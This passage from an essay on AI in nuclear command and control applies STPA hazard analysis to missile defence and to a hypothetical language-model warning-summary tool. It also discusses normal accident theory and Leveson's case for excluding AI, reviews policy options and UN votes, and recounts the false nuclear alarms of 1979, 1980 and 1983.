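In another scenario, a test command reaches live equipment. Staff regularly test the system with a simulator in place of an interceptor. The launch station reports whether it is connected only to simulators or to any live interceptors. If this changes, the fire control computer warns the operator and offers to switch to the matching mode. But the report takes a moment to arrive, so if staff reconnect a live interceptor during a test, the computer could send the station a Fire Enable command meant for the simulator before it registers the change. Again, no component has failed. One possible remedy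 is to label every command "test" or "live" and make the station reject any that does not match its own connection.

In the remaining scenario, enable and disable commands arrive in reverse order. The computer identifies a threat and sends Fire Enable. New data then shows that the object is friendly, so the computer sends Fire Disable on a different communication channel. If Fire Enable is delayed, the station receives it after Fire Disable and remains ready to launch. Leveson says that this may or may not involve a component failure. The cause could be a faulty or degraded channel, or a design that never guaranteed the order. If the commands were numbered, the station could ignore the older one.

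*Engineering a Safer World* reports that the analysts found several previously unknown ways in which the real system could launch an interceptor by mistake. The agency used the results to plan changes and to decide which risks it could accept. These accounts come from the method's inventor and the people who carried out the assessment, and they do not give the likelihood of the scenarios. They also do not report a parallel fault-tree analysis, so it is unclear how many of the scenarios that older method would have found.

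A NASA case allows a rough comparison. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA's experts and an MIT group using STPA separately assessed the agency's new safety organisation. NASA identified about 100 risks, and the MIT group identified about 250, including all of NASA's. The MIT group considered more institutions, such as Congress, which explains a small part of the difference. *Engineering a Safer World* acknowledges that NASA may also have thought of some of the additional risks and discarded them. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods did and more, at lower cost. Because they developed the method, the claim would be stronger if it came from independent researchers.

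### A warning summary for a duty officer

The same steps apply to a hypothetical AI tool. A language model reads satellite alerts, radar reports and intelligence messages, and keeps a duty officer's screen updated with a short summary of possible attacks. The officer decides whether to call a conference with senior commanders.

The losses are a nuclear launch in response to an attack that is not happening and a failure to respond to a real one. The corresponding hazards are that leaders wrongly believe an attack is happening, or do not learn of a real one in time to decide.

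In the control structure, the sensors send data to the tool, the tool informs the officer, and the officer calls or cancels a conference. The tool's summary is technically feedback to the officer, not a command. But the tool also determines what appears on the screen, so analysts can treat "post a warning" as its control action and then look for ways that action could be unsafe.

The tool might omit a warning. Suppose its instructions are to write no more than five lines and to list events with two sources first. On a night with many foreign missile tests, a single satellite alert from an area without radar coverage ranks sixth, so the tool leaves it out. The officer assumes the summary is complete and does not know about the alert.

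The tool might also give a false warning. Suppose every simulated message in an exercise carries the label "exercise", but another program removes the labels to save space before passing the text to the tool. The tool accurately summarises the text it receives, and the officer reads about a simulated launch without the label.

A warning can be accurate when a sensor sends it and wrong by the time it appears. Suppose the tool processes short messages faster than long ones. A long report describes a possible launch, and a few seconds later a short message identifies the object as a falling satellite. The tool finishes processing the correction first, then displays the launch report as the latest news. A similar error occurs in the missile defence scenario, where the enable and disable commands arrive in reverse order.

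Finally, a warning might stay up too long. The tool keeps each warning until its source withdraws it, but the tracking program deletes mistaken tracks without notifying any other program. So the warning is still there when the next officer comes on duty, and she assumes it is current.

These scenarios can occur even when the sensors work and the language model's output contains no fabrications. Each scenario suggests a new requirement, but these requirements have drawbacks.

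| Problem | Possible requirement | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| A warning is missing | List every sensor alert beside the summary | The officer has more to read |
| A warning is wrong | Reject messages that lack a "real" or "exercise" label | A real alert with a damaged label disappears |
| Warnings appear in the wrong order | Sort events by the time of observation | A sensor with a wrong clock puts its report in the wrong place |
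| A warning stays up too long | Remove a warning unless new data confirm it | A real missile disappears from the summary while it is between radars |

The requirement to remove unconfirmed warnings shows why analysts have to repeat the process after changing the design. Removing these warnings prevents an old false alarm from misleading the next officer, but it could also hide a real attack. Analysts who considered only the hazard of mistaking a false alarm for an attack would approve the change.

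The officer's task is harder because she also has to supervise the tool. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, someone who supervises automation needs a process model of the automation as well as of the process it controls. The officer therefore has to know how the tool selects and words its warnings, as well as what is happening in the sky. She also needs information directly from the sensors, or she can't tell when the tool is wrong. The book recommends automation whose workings people can learn and understand, but a language model's choices may not follow any rule that the officer could learn.

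Safeguards can also weaken over time. Officers may check the full list of alerts every night at first, then stop after a year in which it has always matched the summary. *Engineering a Safer World* recommends regular audits to check whether the assumptions behind a hazard analysis still hold. Before the *Columbia* accident, engineers had identified the danger that foam could damage the shuttle's thermal surfaces, but the process for updating the hazard analysis after problems in flight had lapsed. Analysts should repeat the hazard analysis for the summary tool whenever there is a new version of the model or a serious mismatch between the summary and the sensor data.

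### Adapting the method to AI

STPA predates modern language models, but some recent work extends it or similar methods to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a hypothetical AI system working inside a company under several layers of oversight. Mylius found possible causes of harm in the software, the feedback, human judgement and commercial pressure, but does not claim that only STPA could have found them. Because the system was hypothetical, the results show that analysts can apply the method to advanced AI, but not that doing so prevents accidents.

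Mylius answers the frequent criticism that STPA takes too much work by citing a pilot at Google, in which two engineers spent five months part-time analysing the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He also suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small, well-documented tasks. A nuclear command would have to be careful about this, because a model that both wrote the warning summaries and listed the ways they could go wrong might overlook the same things in both tasks.

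The four types of unsafe control action also give analysts little information about the particular weaknesses of a learned model. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a more detailed failure analysis for teams of people and AI, including those in command and control. Analysts draw one decision loop for the person and one for the machine, each with stages for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They then examine every point where information passes between the loops.

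For the machine's output, they ask:

- How often is it acceptable?
- Do its errors follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always produce the same output?
- Can a small change in the input greatly change the output?
- Does it take account of uncertainty and report it?
- How well does it work near the limits of what its designers intended?

They also ask whether the person uses the output as the designers intended, ignores it, or relies on it in unsuitable situations. Finally, they trace each problem back to its causes and forward to its effects.

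Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional air traffic control tool that recommends a landing order for aircraft. If its recommendations keep changing or take too long to understand, the controller may begin to ignore them or accept them without understanding them. This is a worked example rather than a trial with real operators.

Small changes in input could make the warning summary misleading. If slight variations in radar noise made the wording switch repeatedly between "possible launch" and "probable launch", the officer might think that new evidence was arriving when nothing important had changed. Designers could require a larger change in the evidence before the wording changes, but this would also delay some correct updates.

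Other researchers have combined STPA with fault trees. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes such a method for digital controls in nuclear power plants. Analysts use STPA to list hazardous commands, then add them to a fault tree as possible events to show how they could combine with equipment failures.

Williams and Clark tried this on an imaginary but realistic system that supplies water to two steam generators, which remove heat from a reactor. They counted the cut sets, the distinct combinations of events that would be enough to cause the loss of the system. The ordinary fault tree produced 36, and the combined one produced 256:

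| Events in the combination | Number |
|---|---|
| Only failures of non-digital hardware | 36 |
| Hardware failures and hazardous commands | 120 |
| Only hazardous commands | 100 |

In 100 of these combinations, the system could stop working without a failure in its non-digital hardware. The method also helped narrow the search, because eight of the 18 digital components did not appear in any combination.

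Analysts of nuclear command could use the same approach to add sequences to a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The number of combinations does not measure risk, though. Williams and Clark do not assign probabilities to the 100 combinations that consist only of commands, and these might together be rarer than a single hardware failure.

### What STPA cannot calculate

STPA can show how an accident might happen but not how often, which makes tradeoffs difficult to settle. For example, if the summary tool removes unconfirmed warnings, the command needs to know how many false alarms this would prevent and how many real missiles it would hide. STPA can show that both effects are possible but cannot estimate either number. It also cannot show that the probability of an accidental launch is below the ceiling that Saltini and Pan propose.

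The feedback loop between alarms and reported tension has the same problem. A good control diagram would show that each program's output affects the other, so engineers could notice the loop before connecting the programs. But they would have to measure or simulate the loop's strength to know whether the alarms would die out or multiply.

Supporters of STPA point out that probabilities can also mislead. Risk matrices grade dangers by probability and severity, and *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, criticises them for overlooking hazards that nobody can quantify. Mylius thinks expert judgement may work better than calculation where data are scarce and the potential harm is severe.

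Even so, a command with limited time and money has to decide which problems to fix first. Mylius suggests prioritising those that could cause the most serious losses. This is less helpful in nuclear command, where almost every problem with the warning summary could contribute to one of the same two catastrophes. Analysts could instead count, for each problem, how many independent checks would still have to fail before a launch. They could do this without estimating probabilities, but they would need to know which checks are really independent.

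### Only as complete as the diagram

Pereira and colleagues consider it an advantage that STPA has a clear end. The analysis is complete when the analysts have examined every control action, whereas somebody building a fault tree has to judge when it is detailed enough. But STPA covers only what is in the control-structure diagram, which will probably omit a public chatbot that an intelligence analyst uses privately. The diagram may also omit a model that two programs share, since sharing a model is neither a command nor feedback. Leveson's control structures can include the suppliers and managers who develop a system, which gives STPA analysts a place to look for shared models, but they still have to obtain information about those models.

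A wider diagram, such as one that covered all the systems outside NC3 that Shanahan wants to include, would also take much more work. *FSTPA-I* (2013), a proposal to automate parts of STPA, objected that engineers had to check every command in every context by hand. Suppose a system has 40 commands and ten relevant yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is a crisis, whether an exercise is under way and whether a certain radar is working. There are 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of conditions. With four types of unsafe action, the number of cases is:

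40 × 4 × 1,024 = 163,840

Software could generate these cases and eliminate many of them in groups, but experts would still have to judge the rest.

Analysts can miss scenarios even if their diagram is accurate. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, presents a more structured way to carry out the final step of STPA. He reports that it has so far always found cases that had been overlooked, and that its results depend less on who does the analysis. This means that earlier STPA analyses were less complete than they may have seemed, and the new version could also have gaps.

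### Constraints on learned behaviour

Engineers can often write a safety constraint directly into the code of a rule-based program. For instance, they could allow the fire control computer to send Fire Enable only if the radar has updated a track within the past minute. The equivalent constraint for the warning summary is that it must not omit anything that could change the officer's decision. Nobody knows how to write a rule that identifies all such information, and a language model could violate the constraint in ways its developers did not expect. Leveson herself would exclude AI from NC3 because she does not think engineers can make it trustworthy enough.

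*Engineering a Safer World* explains that human controllers are harder to analyse than software because engineers at least know the software's algorithm. Language models do not fit this distinction well, because engineers have the code and the learned settings but cannot tell from these how the model will treat a particular message. They also cannot simply inspect its process model, as they could the list of active tracks in the fire control computer.

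STPA can partly avoid this difficulty because analysts do not have to predict why a model would behave badly. They can assume that it omits a warning, work out what would happen next, and constrain the system around it. For example, a rule-based program could list every sensor alert beside the language model's summary, whatever the summary said. This is a practical response to Cotton's concern about unexpected behaviour because it limits the harm from an error that nobody foresaw.

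The value of a simple program that shows an officer the original alerts beside an AI tool's summary depends on how much she can check. She can compare the summary with three alerts in a few seconds, but with 300 she has to rely on the summary. And if the tool has judged whether a rival's troop movements are an exercise or preparation for war, no simple program can show her the right answer to compare with that judgment.

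## The case for restricting AI because some failures cannot be foreseen

Listing every sensor alert beside an AI summary protects the duty officer if the summary leaves any out, but only because someone foresaw that it might. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems people can never foresee enough of the possible accidents. If that is true of nuclear command, no hazard analysis can make AI safe there, and governments have to decide how much AI to do without.

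### Why Perrow called some accidents normal

Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from two dangerous properties of the system's structure, not because they are frequent. Care and good equipment can delay these accidents but cannot rule them out.

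Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. Coupling is tight when one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to interrupt. Perrow sorted industries by both properties:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most factories | Dams |
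| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear power stations |

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out, showing only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but operators thought the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Perrow thought no organisation could manage both complex interactions and tight coupling well. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures that everyone follows immediately. A warning officer who notices something odd needs the freedom to delay the alarm, but a command that must send orders before missiles land cannot allow much of that freedom.

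The number of possible interactions is also a problem. The estimated 250 systems in American NC3 form 31,125 pairs and about 2.6 million groups of three. Most of these combinations will never matter, but analysts cannot know which ones will without examining them. One new AI tool that exchanged data with all 250 systems would add 250 pairs and another 31,125 groups of three.

Safeguards add parts too, and Perrow warned that they can create new routes to an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium came loose in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Designers had added the zirconium late in construction as a safety measure. An AI equivalent might be a program that monitors the warning network for intruders and disconnects any sensor it flags as compromised. During a real attack, it could disconnect a working radar because it misclassified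 the radar's unusual data as fake.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply the theory to AI in civil infrastructure. They argue that AI often works in tightly coupled networks, where a small disturbance can grow into a system-wide failure, and that more advanced technology will not eliminate surprises. They do not call for a ban, and would let AI act alone where people are too slow, such as in balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, while keeping people in charge of goals and limits in a crisis. They draw on earlier literature rather than measured failures, and do not cover nuclear systems.

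### Near misses in a well-run organisation

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's theory on US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose them as a hard case for the theory because they had strict discipline and plenty of money, and had never caused an accidental detonation or war. In declassified records he found many near misses, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

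On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, which ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape of a simulated attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The false report came from a safeguard the air force had added in a hurry, when it turned this radar towards Cuba to give more warning during the crisis.

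Sagan describes a case involving the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The air force kept a bomber circling nearby so that if communications with the base failed, the crew could report whether it still existed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, it could have caused the kind of false warning it was there to correct, because commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, much as they would in a Soviet attack.

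Sagan set this record against a rival view, high-reliability theory, which grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, where crews did dangerous work with very few accidents. They found leaders who put safety first, backups for people as well as machines, constant training, and junior staff with authority to stop an operation, such as a low-ranking sailor who can halt a landing on a carrier.

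Sagan concluded that his evidence gave more support to Perrow. He also thought military organisations learn badly from mistakes, because secrecy keeps outsiders away and officers have reasons to hide errors. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed any organisation could be free of accidents.

The near misses cannot settle the argument. A high-reliability theorist can point out that somebody stopped the interceptors, and Perrow's supporters can answer that he might have arrived a minute later. The conditions for high reliability are more informative. Carrier crews land aircraft thousands of times a year and see at once when something goes wrong. Staff who use an AI tool in early warning could get similar practice with everyday errors, such as a mislabelled satellite, but not with a real attack or a severe crisis. A new version of the model might also make some of what they had learned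 out of date.

A weakness of Perrow's theory is that it does not measure how much danger a new safeguard adds. Suppose ten false warnings a century reach senior commanders. An AI filter that removed eight and caused one of a new kind would leave three. The filter would have created a new route to failure, as Perrow predicted, but the command would still be safer with it. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson and three colleagues argued that both theories use vague concepts and confuse safety with reliability, and that Perrow's is too pessimistic and high reliability theory too optimistic.

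### Leveson's case for leaving AI out

Leveson's reason for excluding AI from NC3 is different from Perrow's. She thinks engineers can control complex systems if they can justify their confidence in the parts and the connections between them. But she argues that they cannot justify that confidence for AI now or in the foreseeable future.

She attributes the past safety of nuclear systems to conservative engineering, in which designers kept systems simple, isolated them and avoided software in critical functions. Her model for this approach is the protection against accidental detonation, which uses three principles. Isolation keeps electrical energy away from the detonators. Incompatibility means that only a distinctive signal, which lightning or a short circuit would not produce, can arm the weapon. Inoperability means that a fire or crash disables the weapon before its barriers fail. These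 protections rely mostly on simple mechanical devices, which engineers can test very thoroughly.

Leveson mentions the bomber crashes at Thule and at Palomares in Spain as incidents in which no nuclear detonation occurred. They are poor evidence for the three principles, because US weapons only began to receive the modern version of these features in the late 1970s. Avoiding a detonation of the older bombs in both crashes may have depended more on luck.

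One of her examples shows how software can defeat a simple precaution even when the software and its operator both do what they are supposed to do. A navy pilot was told to aim a dummy missile at the aircraft in front and fire it as a test. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software chose a live missile that was in a better position.

Leveson praises the space shuttle's flight software, which had extraordinarily few errors. NASA specified in detail what the software had to do before anyone wrote code, kept direct control of the work, and tested and reviewed every change. A language model's developers cannot follow this process, because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than a detailed specification. A military command that bought the model from a company would also have much less control over changes than NASA had.

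USPID, an Italian association of scientists for disarmament, presented a similar argument to the United Nations. It said the hazards of military AI come from people's limited ability to understand, predict and control learned systems, and it expressed exceptionally grave concern about NC3 and adjacent systems.

The two arguments for restriction lead to different conclusions about future AI. If researchers found a way to verify a model's behaviour, Leveson's objection would weaken but Perrow's would remain, because even a flawless model adds interactions and may speed up the chain. Leveson also concedes that nuclear forces will not be able to avoid software in critical functions. She would cut complexity as far as is practical and analyse what remains with better methods, because leaders would not accept the loss of capability that a truly simple system might require.

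### What governments could restrict

The most direct policy is to exclude AI from named functions. A government might ban machine learning from deciding whether an attack is real, ranking nuclear strikes and authenticating orders, but allow it to predict when a generator needs repair. Inspectors within the command could check procurement against the list of banned uses. The ban would also prevent AI errors nobody had imagined, as long as they would have begun inside an excluded function. Choosing the functions still requires some foresight, and a permitted maintenance program could affect attack warning if it wrongly took a radar out of service.

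Another policy allows AI but keeps some independent channels that don't use it. In the earlier calculation, a shared AI filter reduced the chance that two alarms meant an attack from 91% to 2%. Suppose the radar data bypassed the filter and produced ten times as many false alarms as before. Two alarms would then mean an attack about half the time. The noisier radar would be far more useful than the filtered one, because it would not repeat the filter's mistakes. The command would have to keep people trained to read the raw data, and decide in advance what to do when the channels disagreed.

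More time to decide would help regardless of what caused the error. In Barrett and colleagues' model, staff fail to resolve 40% of false alarms in time when missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine. If leaders could wait another 30 minutes, the same formula would leave about one in 13,000 unresolved. The formula assumes that staff keep finding answers at a steady rate, which may not hold for a clever forgery. Even so, waiting loosens the coupling in Perrow's sense, and nobody has to predict which program will fail.

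The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends moving away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. India has proposed UN resolutions since 1998 that urge states to take weapons off high alert, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Such changes make it less certain that weapons will always be usable when ordered, because a president who waits may lose the missiles in silos and has to trust that submarines and communications will survive.

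The Arms Control Association also suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks", devices in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. Perrow would probably have been wary of these, because a firebreak is another component that could fail. One that misidentified an authorised order as an escalating AI action, and blocked it, would create a different danger.

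A project with the same name has a broader aim. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint effort with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to develop a menu of specific policies for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations. The partners consider existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot", and think that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. They plan to bring scholars together to draft the policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the American case, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. The project description does not name any specific policies.

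### Reviews that come round again

Restrictions can become outdated, so some of their supporters want independent experts to examine nuclear systems regularly. A fail-safe review looks for ways those systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress required another in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022.

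In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for AI-informed reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Its author, Isabelle Williams, argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because companies drive its development and because it interacts across nuclear systems rather than being a separate piece of hardware. Developers of advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

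Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Williams says these assumptions may no longer hold. She also doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must use AI to keep up.

A review cannot list unforeseeable failures, but it can find out where staff actually use AI, including tools outside NC3, and collect near misses that a command would prefer to keep to itself. Sagan's research suggests that reviewers would need independence and access to secret records to do this, since the public learned of many incidents only decades later. They would also need a rule for systems they could not judge. If every doubtful tool stayed in service until somebody proved it dangerous, a review would do little about unforeseen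 failures. Removing a tool unless its users can justify it would be close to Leveson's policy.

A review every five years would also miss most versions of a model that its developer updated every few months. The command could freeze the version between reviews, but that would delay security fixes.

### What restraint would cost

Nuclear systems also fail without AI. A faulty chip and misloaded training tapes caused past false alarms, and in October 2010 a hardware fault cut the US Air Force's contact with 50 Minuteman missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) calls the modernisation of American NC3 "long-overdue". Leveson's argument is for simple equipment, which need not be old, so a government could replace the ageing hardware without adding AI. But it might have to give up some of the improvements in warning and network security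 that supporters expect from AI, and nobody has shown which choice is less risky.

Exclusion also does little about AI used in intelligence or conventional planning, such as the hypothetical image model that counted fuel trucks as missile launchers. A ban on every such tool would remove AI from much of the military, which no major power seems likely to accept. Independent channels are more practical, because an adviser can ask for the original photograph before the launcher count affects a nuclear decision.

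Rivals may not show the same restraint. Saltini warned that fear of falling behind could push the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to race to install AI before anyone had verified its reliability. Votes at the United Nations suggest that a common rule would be hard to reach. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), a resolution proposed by Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI.

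The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for further talks on military AI in general. The United States and Russia also voted against that text, but France and the United Kingdom did not.

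France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised human control in 2022, so the vote does not mean that the opponents want machines to launch nuclear weapons. But the resolution covers whole command systems, not only the actions that a government considers critical. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

Mexico was still promoting human control in November 2026. *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reported that its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said AI must never make a decision involving weapons of mass destruction. In the Assembly's disarmament debate in October, India said that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Lima statements, both concern only the decision itself, on which agreement is easiest.

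Some restrictions depend less on reciprocity than others. If an AI filter makes a state more likely to launch by mistake, that state gains by removing it, whatever its rivals do. It can also keep an independent radar channel without anyone's agreement. Giving up prompt retaliation unilaterally is harder, because the risk to the state's silos depends on what its rival can do. A state's own restraint also cannot protect it from a false warning in another country's command centre, though a rival that no longer fears a hasty launch has less reason to rush its own.

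## Whether people stop a false warning

Much of the disagreement over AI in nuclear command depends on three factual questions. Do people interrupt a chain of errors before it ends in a launch? Do simulated crises reveal escalation that emerges when several systems interact? Can tests find very rare failures?

Whether people stop a false warning matters most to supporters of AI as decision support, who rely on human judgement to catch the software's mistakes. The historical evidence is also best on this question, because American and Soviet officers have received false warnings of nuclear attack and rejected them.

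### November 1979: a realistic attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Software simulating an attack for a test of NORAD's computers had somehow fed the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure and could not. Their commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

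The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defence secretary Harold Brown described what happened next in a report to President Jimmy Carter, attached to a White House memo, Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's own staff could not tell at first that the warning was false, because the simulation was realistic. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had direct feeds from some of the sensors and noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

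The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. Brown wrote that the Threat Assessment Conference dismissed the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment, possibly because it uses a different end point.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Wright (2015) adds in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. Brown's report is closer to the event, though he also had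 reason to reassure the president.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by continuously sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

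SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared and then filled again. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, adds that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so officers could see from the start that the sensors had detected nothing.

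People stopped the error from reaching the president, but their safeguards also extended the cascade after they had recognised the mistake. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, the conference prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. The alert ended about half an hour after the first false reading.

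NORAD then added a software check to recognise the fault. When the fault returned on 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce it, the check did not immediately recognise it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD's staff were more reliable than the check. They reported no confidence in the warning, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

Sources disagree about whether one well-known story took place in 1979 or 1980. Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, wrote that a military aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, and then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019)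 dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June better, but Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits November. If the story is accurate, the warning reached Brzezinski well before the correction did.

### September 1983: five missiles

The Soviet case is less well documented, and much of it rests on the later recollections of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The usual explanation is that the satellite misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

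Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had not been certain. He explained that he did not expect a country to begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. He also said that his technical background made him more willing than his colleagues to question the computer. Ground radars could not yet confirm or contradict the satellite, because the missiles would have been below their horizon. The radars detected nothing in the following minutes.

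Low political tension cannot explain his decision. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that, to varying degrees, senior figures in the Soviet leadership, military and intelligence services feared a Western first strike that year.

### What helped, and what AI could take away

The three cases had different things in common with each other:

| | November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | September 1983 |
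|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent attack | Realistic and very large | Random numbers | Implausibly small |
| Independent data | Contradicted the warning within about a minute | Contradicted it from the start | Not available when Petrov decided |
| Relations between the superpowers | Disputed | Tense after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Very tense |
| Trust in the warning system | No known reason for doubt | Weakened by the 1979 alarm | Low, because it was new |

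Independent data seem to have been the most useful, since they showed that even the realistic attack of 1979 was false. Besides NORAD's processed data, SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and from Pave Paws, a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles. But Hart and Goldwater note that all the other sensors reported only to NORAD. If an error had occurred at NORAD in the data from the radars that tracked ICBMs, the other command posts would have had a harder time catching it.

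An AI tool could weaken this protection without changing any sensor. If it merged every feed into one picture and the command removed the old displays to reduce clutter, officers would lose the comparison that worked in 1979. If all the command posts saw the same picture, they would also lose one of the clues from June 1980, when they grew suspicious partly because their screens showed different things. Sharing data more widely, as Cotton and Correll want, doesn't rule out keeping a second route for the raw data, but somebody has to pay for that route and train people to use it.

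Language models could make absurd warnings look plausible. An officer who sees 220 missiles listed as having already landed, while her own building is undamaged, knows that something is wrong. A model asked to summarise the same data might leave out the impact times and report a large attack in progress. The summary would also tend to describe what the sensors had detected, so it could omit the most important fact in June 1980, which was that they had detected nothing.

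Time helped in both American cases. Officers needed about a minute to notice contradictions and several more to agree on what they meant. AI would help here only if commanders still gave officers those minutes to check the warning.

The effect of low tension is harder to assess. Wright thinks relations were good enough in November 1979 to encourage scepticism, while the National Security Archive describes them as already difficult. Officers also rejected warnings in 1980 and 1983, which were tense years. But none of the three warnings came during an acute crisis, and an AI intelligence tool that wrongly reported enemy preparations could make it seem that one was under way.

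Petrov had doubts about satellites that had recently entered service, but such distrust would probably fade as a new system proved itself. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a collection of essays, describes users' trust in new technology as swinging between irrational scepticism and overconfidence. Neither attitude depends much on whether a particular warning is right.

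Agahi argues the opposite, that AI could help people reject false alarms by spotting unusual sensor readings that indicate a malfunction. The events of 1980 support the general idea, since a program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its incoming data would have caught the faulty chip. NORAD later installed such a program, but it did not need AI. The failure of the first software fix also shows why such a program should supplement the officers' own comparison.

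### Only the survivors are on record

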